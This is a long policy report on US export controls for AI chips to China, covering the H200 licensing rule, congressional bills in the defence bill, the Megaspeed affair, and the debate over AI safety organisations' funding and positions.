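Microsoft argued against Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in February 2025 because the limits on countries such as Poland and India would hurt its plans to build data centres there. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the AI race. He was talking about markets other than China, although the argument for selling chips to China is similar. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act.

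Both companies buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, and the act would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue. They also compete with Chinese cloud companies. Their support therefore isn't much evidence that they shared the hawks' fears about the Chinese military. Anthropic also supported the act and needs a great deal of computing power, but it had called for tighter controls well before Congress considered the act.

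OpenAI's position was less clear. In March 2025 it advised the White House to keep restrictions on China while making it easier for friendly countries to buy American AI. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his instinct was that export controls would not work, since China could build its own factories or find other ways around them. His doubts about the policy did not amount to support for selling chips to China.

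### The January rule and the 42–2 vote

BIS turned Trump's announcement into a rule in January 2026. A chip can now get case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory can deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes of data per second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,824 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second, meets both conditions. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is

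2,250 × 16 = 36,000

and BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence.

The rule also limits volume. For any given chip, a company can send China at most half as much computing power as it has shipped to customers in the United States. In a statement reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks's office says the administration had incorporated the core principles of the GAIN AI Act into the rule. The required certificate of sufficient American supply supports this claim, but the rule also made it possible to sell China a much better chip than before.

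It emerged in December that Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter had told four members of Congress that the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies for comments, and Teter relayed their position to US agencies. The Straits Times reported this in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, based on a summary from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Officials often consult companies about rules that affect them, but here the Chinese buyers were among the companies the conditions were meant to restrain. It is not clear whether the department adopted any of their suggestions.

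The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded to the H200 decision within weeks. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had written the AI Overwatch Act, which would treat sales of advanced chips somewhat like arms sales. Sacks endorsed an online campaign against the bill, but the committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), with nearly all its Republicans voting for a check on their own president's recent decision.

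### How the bills got into the Senate's defence bill

Banks took up a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act and presented it as support for Trump, because it would write into law his refusal to sell Blackwell chips. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group with hawkish views on China, endorsed the bill in the same terms in April.

In June, officials worried that Chinese companies had already obtained Blackwells through subsidiaries outside China, and the administration issued guidance to close this loophole, according to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same month, Moolenaar backed another bipartisan bill to protect the chip controls, according to *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

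In July Senate leaders put the AI Overwatch Act into a package of changes to the defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. A news story republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) called this "a big win for China hawks". AI safety groups also welcomed the move, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco). Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

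Two senators introduced four more bills in August, on export controls, espionage and tracking China's AI capabilities (IANS, *US senators target China tech loopholes*, 2026). Mills reports that by September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Mills writes for a small AI news site, but the report is plausible because Nvidia had done much the same the year before.

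Trump met Xi Jinping that month, and Democrats feared that he would offer chips as part of a deal. Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. She and Senator Andy Kim joined Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, for a news conference about the meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### What the four bills would do

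The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales themselves. The Commerce Department can currently tighten or loosen the rules without asking Congress. Under the House bill as Mast introduced it, the department would have to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences for China, and Congress could block the sale during that time by passing a joint resolution. This power would be limited, because the president could veto the resolution and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades but has never stopped one with a joint resolution.

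The Senate version puts more of the burden on the Commerce Department. It would ban the best chips outright for a period. For lesser chips such as the H200, the department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, break existing restrictions on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. The department would also have to license each export individually. The bill would not overturn the H200 decision. A future Commerce secretary could still approve H200s for China, but would have to justify the sales in writing.

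The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling, in which a company in Singapore, for example, might buy chips legally and then pass them on to China. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors sold abroad and to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. A chip can estimate its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time a signal takes to return sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Nvidia and other companies objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, because Chinese officials already suspected it of building trackers into the H20.

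The MATCH Act is about the machines that make chips. American companies already face tight limits on selling these to China, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan can still sell some of their equipment there. The bill would give US officials a period to negotiate matching restrictions with allied governments. If the talks failed, the administration would have to apply American controls to the foreign companies directly.

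An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped those companies from maintaining restricted machines they had already sold to China. The machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban could have reduced China's output fairly quickly. Eastland reports that negotiators softened this part, and companies would now need American permission to maintain the machines. ASML has a lot at stake, as it expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The bill might even benefit Nvidia by slowing its Chinese competitors.

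The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require a licence for renting out computing power on controlled chips, even when the chips stay in another country. BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 already restricts much of this, but a statute would settle doubts about the rule's legal basis.

### How the Megaspeed affair changed the politics

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed that Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether it had smuggled some of them to China.

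These are allegations, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Beijing has denied that Alice Huang is a spy, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* in The Korea Times. Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. In written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy. The Business Times reports that he also conceded under oath, on 1 December, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

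The most important development for policy was that Congress started to examine how the Commerce Department had handled both Megaspeed and the H200. According to the Times, department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November, the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

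Mast's committee also published licensing records. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The total is more than four times Kessler's estimate of how many chips Huawei could make in 2025.

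But these were approvals, and Lau and colleagues note that none of the chips had shipped by May. Nvidia has since said that it stopped H200 shipments to China. The records are good evidence of what the administration was willing to allow, but they don't show that China received 880,000 chips. Reuters reports that a Chinese university with close military ties bought some H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. If that is right, some H200s did reach China, either later or by other routes.

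The administration also tightened its own rules in November. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented chips abroad provided 24% of China's AI computing power, which suggests how much the remote-access rule could matter. The rule also tightened exports of advanced Nvidia chips to five countries, including Malaysia, where much of the rented hardware is.

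The effect will depend on how the Commerce Department judges companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which run online shops or social media and also develop advanced AI models. To use the commercial exemption, an applicant must show that the data centre does only commercial work that poses no threat to national security. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thought even "half-hearted enforcement" would make a big difference. People in the industry expect some small operators to smuggle their chips into China instead.

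### Who changed position

Nvidia changed its position most visibly. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-tracking software, and signalled that it was open to government limits on sales to American adversaries. Three days later Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. When Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act detrimental, Huang said he did not recall the remark. But that week Huang also repeated Nvidia's main argument, that shutting the company out of China would hand Huawei a protected market.

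By then Nvidia was earning almost no revenue from Chinese data centres, so concessions cost it less than they would have in early 2025. It also faced hostile committees and needed to improve its standing in Washington. Both facts make it hard to tell whether the company changed its views or only its tactics.

Republican leaders also moved towards new limits. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that he favoured limiting China's access and saw a "developing consensus" in Congress. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, thought new limits were very likely. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in that month's elections and will take control in January 2027, so Republicans had a reason to settle the terms before then. The Democratic leaders, Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, also wanted the restrictions in this year's bill.

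Trump's position has changed less than his decisions suggest. He has been willing to sell China older chips for a share of the revenue, and has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips out of China. His cabinet disagrees about enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly led criticism of Lutnick's record, though the White House publicly backs Lutnick.

### Where the defence bill stands

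On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts in the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve, and that the bills had changed little. The House's defence bill had contained nothing comparable, so the negotiators largely accepted the Senate's approach. The agreement did not cover the Remote Access Security Act, but the AI Overwatch Act now includes provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

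As of 4 December 2026 the negotiators had not released the final text, and reports disagree about how long its ban on chip sales to China would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. Eastland, writing after Scott's decision, reports a ban of "at least 18 months", which fits the 18 months in Banks's statement from July. Eastland's figure is probably closer to the final bill, because Lau and colleagues were describing drafts that circulated in November.

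The difference matters because a ban that lasts 18 months from the end of December 2026 would expire in mid-2028, while Trump is still president. Blackwell will be an old chip by then, since Nvidia is already selling its successor, Vera Rubin. The administration could then approve Blackwell for China much as it approved the H200, and the main obstacles would be the certifications and notice to Congress. Under a permanent ban, a president who wanted to sell those chips would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

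Both chambers still have to pass the bill and Trump has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants the military spending and will have to sign almost anything attached to it. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former congressman Todd Tiahrt urged his old colleagues to leave the chip measures out, arguing that this would protect American technology without harming the chip industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace in the same report that there was up to a 65% chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing. His estimate was published on the morning of 3 December, before news of Scott's approval, so the odds are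 probably better now.

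## What have critics accused AI safety advocates of?

AI safety groups and China hawks welcomed the same chip measures in the Senate's defence bill. Even so, technology investors, AI companies and Trump officials have accused safety advocates of helping China, mainly by trying to regulate American companies and by talking to Chinese scientists. The socialist magazine Jacobin has made nearly the opposite accusation, that safety advocates steered the Biden administration into chip controls meant to hold China back.

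Grant records support part of Jacobin's claim. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $102 million between 2019 and 2021, and several people who worked on the controls came from CSET. The records do not show that the foundation told anyone what to recommend about chips.

### Regulation and the race with China

American companies used China as an argument against regulation before AI safety became a political issue. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". On this view, a rule that slows American companies is dangerous even if it prevents accidents.

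Critics used this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for stopsb1047.com, a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

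In 2025 opponents of regulation used the same argument against state AI laws in general. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". That August, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. The fund promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

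*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that this reasoning depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that a country is safer if it races ahead without safeguards. Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

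That figure can support either side. If the gap is that small, deregulation probably can't give American companies a long lead, but a company that stops for several months of testing could also lose the lead it has. Abiri's argument that good regulation can help innovation is also uncertain, since he acknowledges that much of the research is about environmental rules. Some safety advocates do want to slow American companies, and have called for a pause in developing more capable models. They would reply that the delay is worth it if it prevents a catastrophe.

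These critics objected to rules for companies at home, and none of them accused safety advocates of opposing export controls. A person can support both safety tests in California and keeping Nvidia's chips out of China.

### The Sanders panel

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, faced a harsher version of the accusation in 2026. On 29 April he held a 75-minute public panel at the Capitol on AI's threat to human survival. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) lists among the speakers Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who founded the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, and Xue Lan, who heads I-AIIG, an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zeng Yi, the dean of a Beijing institute for AI safety, also spoke. The Chinese researchers joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese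 and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

The attacks began before the panel met. Fox News (2026) described Xue and Zeng as officials linked to China's science ministry who supported Beijing's preferred model of AI governance. Stoll wrote in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that Sanders was working with people "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party". Kelly of the American Edge Project claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

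A Washington Post editorial, quoted in the China newsletter Pekingnology, called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in its headline. The Post described Xue and Zeng as academics and noted that they had argued for involving the United Nations.

Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

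Sanders's critics had a point about the speakers, because Tsinghua is a state university and its professors may not be free to contradict Beijing in public. They also had a point about data centres, because in March Sanders had announced a bill for a moratorium on new ones. But a moratorium would slow American AI whether or not he spoke to Chinese scientists, so it isn't evidence that the panel itself helped China.

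The most concrete worry about cooperation concerns Bernie Sanders's next proposal. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released by his Senate office on 11 May, he asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists share "technical information" and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behaviour. This could help Chinese developers if the scientists shared ways to make models more capable, but much less if they shared only tests for dangerous behaviour.

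By then the Trump administration was also planning to discuss AI risks with China. Transformer cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bessent would lead the talks. He could reasonably say that a negotiation between governments differs from a public panel, but he evidently did not object to all discussion of AI with China.

### The claim that safety advocates were behind the controls

Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists "key players" in the October 2022 chip controls. Longtermists believe that protecting the distant future, and so preventing human extinction, should be a moral priority. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Trump's officials later started complaining about "doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear an AI catastrophe.

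Jacobin put it more strongly the following year. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) said that the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its evidence was that senior White House officials had written and spoken at length, while members of CSET, about using export rules to slow Chinese AI. This is good evidence that people who already favoured controls got into a position to impose them, but weaker evidence that CSET directed the controls, because officials can act on views they formed in an earlier job without taking instructions from their old employer.

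Sacks attacked the same donors for a different reason in November 2025. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his claim that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Sacks took the $1 billion figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She considers the organisations a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one.

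Sacks supported his claim with a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, though the poll doesn't show what caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. The $1 billion also covers research into AI risks and ways to reduce them, so it is not purely a publicity budget.

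In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang accused safety advocates, whom he called "doomers", of frightening policymakers with science fiction. He said he had been surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated into Washington D.C.", and that fear sometimes helped them raise money or secure "regulatory capture", meaning rules written in their own favour. Shortly before, he had argued that American technology should be sold in China, but the harm he described was slower adoption of AI in the United States, and he did not say that doomers had written the chip controls.

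Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Some arguments for the controls depend on that idea. If he is right, there is less reason to hold China back at a decisive moment in the next few years, though the military reasons for the controls would remain.

The critics disagree about how safety advocates used their influence. Sacks and Huang accuse them of making Americans too afraid of AI, while Jacobin accuses them of using fear of AI to make American policy more hostile to China.

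### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, publishes its grants, which are funded mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the $55 million that launched CSET. Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, lists another large payment in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* covers a $10.5 million gift to RAND in October 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists a $10 million gift in September 2025.

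| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years | Good Ventures |
| Technology policy fellowship | January 2022 | $2,869,940 | The cohort that became Horizon's first | Open Philanthropy |
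| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Policy training and research | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training, research, graduate school and a China studies centre | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2024 | $2,500,000 | Policy training and research | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | 2025 | $2,500,000 | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
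| RAND | September 2025 | $10,000,000 | AI evaluation and testing | Longterm Wiki |

Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $5 million for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The three grants to CSET total $101.9 million, and the seven gifts to RAND total $42 million.

CSET's other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in 2019 for CSET's programme on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation gave the programme another $3 million in 2022.

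The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people in technology policy and places them in government offices and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) names Open Philanthropy as Horizon's initial funder. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which uses tax filings, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, out of about $30.1 million it received from all funders between 2022 and 2024. Nearly $11 million more came in 2024 through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both pass on money for other donors, whom the filings do not name, so nobody can work out from the filings how much of Horizon's money came from any one person. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no money from governments or companies.

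### Did the money decide the policy?

All the RAND gifts came after the October 2022 rule, so they cannot explain it. They could have influenced later rules, such as the AI Diffusion Rule, but showing this would take evidence of what RAND's researchers told officials and whether the officials listened. The 2022 fellowship paid for 15 people. Five of them worked in government, in offices that included the Pentagon and a Senate subcommittee but not the Commerce Department or the White House, which produced the chip controls.

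CSET got its money early enough that it could have influenced the export controls. Open Philanthropy openly wanted CSET to influence policy, describing the center's goals as advising policymakers and preparing staff for "key roles within the policy community". It also chose a leader, Matheny, who it believed shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding staff, had worked at Open Philanthropy. A donor can influence policy a great deal by choosing people whose judgement it trusts, without telling them what to write.

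But Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the grant do not read like a plan to hold China back. It wrote in 2019 that national security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority" and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more dangerous. In 2022 the Biden administration adopted the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", which is close to what the foundation had warned against. The foundation also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and cause premature regulation.

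These were public statements that CSET's staff reviewed before publication, so they may leave out private hopes. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million in August 2021, after Khan had published his case for controls on chipmaking machines, so it evidently did not object strongly to that work and may have liked it. However, the 2019 grant description does not mention chips or export controls, and the October 2022 rule went further than Khan had proposed. A grant that depended on CSET taking a particular position, or a message about chips from the foundation to CSET's researchers, would be much stronger evidence that the foundation directed CSET's work.

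When Roytburg asked about Sacks's accusation, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that AI had enormous potential but posed "some unprecedented risks". The spokesperson added that leaders of both parties shared this view and that the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. Adelstein described the network as "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. Neither addressed CSET's part in the chip controls, which Sacks had not raised.

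### What the accusers and the accused stand to gain

Most of these critics had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and Meta builds AI models. Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in several technology companies, including Meta and Amazon, and Krishnan is a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Jacobin had no similar business interest, but it opposed a new Cold War and had a political reason to blame one on rich donors.

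Nvidia loses Chinese sales when Washington imposes the chip controls that China hawks and some safety advocates support, and Huang has criticised both groups. On the Bg2 podcast in 2025, he said people wore the label "China hawk" as a badge of honour when it was "a badge of shame". An article in Domino Theory replied that China had detained more than a million Uyghurs and threatened Taiwan long before Huang had heard the term. It added that he answered to shareholders who would profit from Chinese sales.

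Some writers have turned the accusation of helping China back on Sacks. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a passage reproduced in Scene Wiki's *David Sacks*, points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules on China grounds also support Nvidia's chip exports. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says that Sacks was instrumental in the deal to allow chip sales to China and wrote Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Sacks argues that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which would make his positions consistent. If he is wrong, the sales probably help Chinese AI more directly than a safety-testing law in California would.

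Safety advocates have interests too. Organisations that work on AI risk need donors to take the risk seriously, so Huang's remark about fundraising has some basis. Anthropic would gain if chip controls held back its Chinese competitors. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

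These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Adelstein told Roytburg that some wealthy people agree AI is a serious risk, but that this "isn't an argument against it". By the same standard, Nvidia's profits don't refute its argument that export controls help Huawei.

### Can both accusations be true?

These accusations can be true of different people. A campaigner in Sacramento might slow American companies with a testing law while a researcher in Washington argues for limits on chip sales to China. One person could do both, hoping to slow AI development everywhere. But chip controls would slow Chinese companies as well, so it would be hard to say this person was helping China without working out which country lost more time.

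The same people cannot have designed the chip controls and opposed them. Stoll portrays AI's critics as partners of Beijing, while Jacobin portrays effective altruists as stirring up hostility to it. These accounts also conflict, unless they describe different people. Both could be true of a loose collection of organisations, which might include a think tank that wants to contain China and a campaign group that wants to work with it. They are harder to believe together the more tightly a few donors control the whole movement, because those donors would be funding conflicting policies.

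## What positions have AI safety organisations taken on chip controls?

Five AI safety organisations took positions on chip controls between the last months of the Biden administration and July 2026. Four asked the US government for tighter controls. The fifth, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), generally supported Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and suggested changes. The organisations' letters, consultation replies and endorsements are better evidence of what they wanted than their critics' accounts, and they did not argue in any of them for selling China more advanced chips. Most of their reasons were about China, and they also gave AI catastrophe as a reason in only three of the eleven documents counted below.

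### Which organisations to count

Anyone who picks organisations after reading their statements can prove almost anything, so the list should come first. It has eleven names:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group headed by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson
- the Center for AI Safety, together with its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund
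- the Future of Life Institute (FLI)
- the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research non-profit
- MIRI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, founded in 2000
- Encode, an advocacy group that grew out of a youth movement
- PauseAI US and ControlAI, which campaign to stop companies from building ever more powerful AI
- the Center for AI Policy, the Secure AI Project and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaign for safeguards on AI

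The count covers only the first five, though the other six may have had positions too. For example, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave odds on the chip measures in the defence bill, but his forecast does not show whether he supported them.

The gap matters most for PauseAI US and ControlAI. Groups that want AI development to stop everywhere may see little point in a policy meant to keep America ahead, so including them could show more disagreement among safety organisations. But MIRI also wants dangerous AI development to stop, and it supported the controls.

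This section gives each organisation one of five labels: "asked for tighter controls", "supported with reservations", "no position found", "criticised" or "opposed". Asking for tighter controls includes asking for better enforcement, or asking the government to keep a restriction it was about to drop. "No position found" does not imply opposition, because a small non-profit can't answer every consultation, and one that works on state laws has little reason to write to BIS about chips.

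### The White House consultation of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in an AI Action Plan. Replies from four of the five organisations can be compared fairly directly, because all four were advising the same officials at the same time.

IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) made the most specific requests on chips. IAPS wanted BIS to restrict Nvidia's H20, which was then legal to sell to China, and to review whether some consumer graphics cards needed stronger controls. It also proposed a federal task force against smuggling, a trial registry of chips, a study of location checks, and whistleblower rewards funded by penalties on violators.

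IAPS argued that controls would affect the use of AI sooner than its development. It cited an estimate that AI companies use 60–80% of their computing power to run models for users. A Chinese company short of chips would therefore have to choose between serving its customers and doing research. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released models that IAPS put about six months behind the best American ones. IAPS blamed this on gaps in the 2022 rule, which it thought the US government should close.

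It presented some of its proposals as a way to sell more chips. If the government could tell where chips were, companies could export to riskier places, such as the Middle East, with less danger that the chips would end up in China.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* summarises a reply that went further on location checks, calling for them to be compulsory for advanced chips. The Action Fund, which was founded to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, also wanted "robust export controls" and a broad system of licences and notifications. It suggested that the AI Safety Institute, the government's main office for testing AI models for dangers, could be used to enforce export controls.

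The Action Fund based its advice on a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, Wang then headed the data company Scale AI, and Schmidt had led the commission whose 2021 report to Congress recommended limits on chipmaking machines. The Action Fund combined typical concerns of both camps, asking the government to keep chips away from "rogue actors" and to develop offensive cyber capabilities that would deter rival countries from high-risk AI projects.

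The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) opened by calling for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control and for compulsory off-switches on advanced ones. A later section, on ending "the free giveaway of US frontier AI technology to adversaries", proposed export controls on the most dangerous models and new controls on the chips that run them. The proposal for model controls came 15 months before Lutnick's order to Anthropic.

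Under FLI's plan, BIS would license any cluster of advanced chips above a certain size. The chips would need regular signals from authorised servers, and would shut down if the signals stopped or if the chips detected that they were outside an approved area. FLI compared this to a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go. The plan did not limit the licences to clusters abroad, so it could also have covered American data centres, making it a control on AI development in general as well as on exports.

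Jason Van Beek, who wrote the submission, had spent 20 years working for John Thune, now the Senate Republican leader. He was writing to a Republican White House, and his first heading was about protecting the presidency from "an out-of-control AI or rival authority".

MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* put more weight on working with China, recommending coordination with it on AI governance as well as maintaining American technological leadership and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI believes AI could drive humanity extinct, but told the White House that its advice held "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk". MIRI mentions no chip measure in its summary of the submission, so the count excludes the submission.

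### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, ARI urged the agency to restrict exports of advanced chips and some model weights to countries that were not allies, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*. ARI's president, Carson, said that "we have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI" and that the Chinese Communist Party would exploit any loophole. He predicted that big technology companies would "whine and moan". ARI also pointed to a letter from the House select committee on China, which had asked BIS for clear limits on countries that host Chinese military bases.

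MIRI sent BIS its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 14 May 2025, the month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. MIRI expressed "general support" for the rule as a way of "improving US national security and reducing catastrophic AI risks", and discussed how the rule would affect a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. None of the other four organisations connected its chip proposals so directly to stopping AI development.

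MIRI was mainly concerned that such a rule would quickly go out of date. Programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a fixed limit on chips restrains AI less each year. MIRI was also concerned about the rule's focus on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Developers have since put more computing power into later training and into letting models work through a problem for longer, and a rule written around pre-training can miss both. MIRI also proposed changing the amounts of computing power the rule allocated and its definition of a controlled model.

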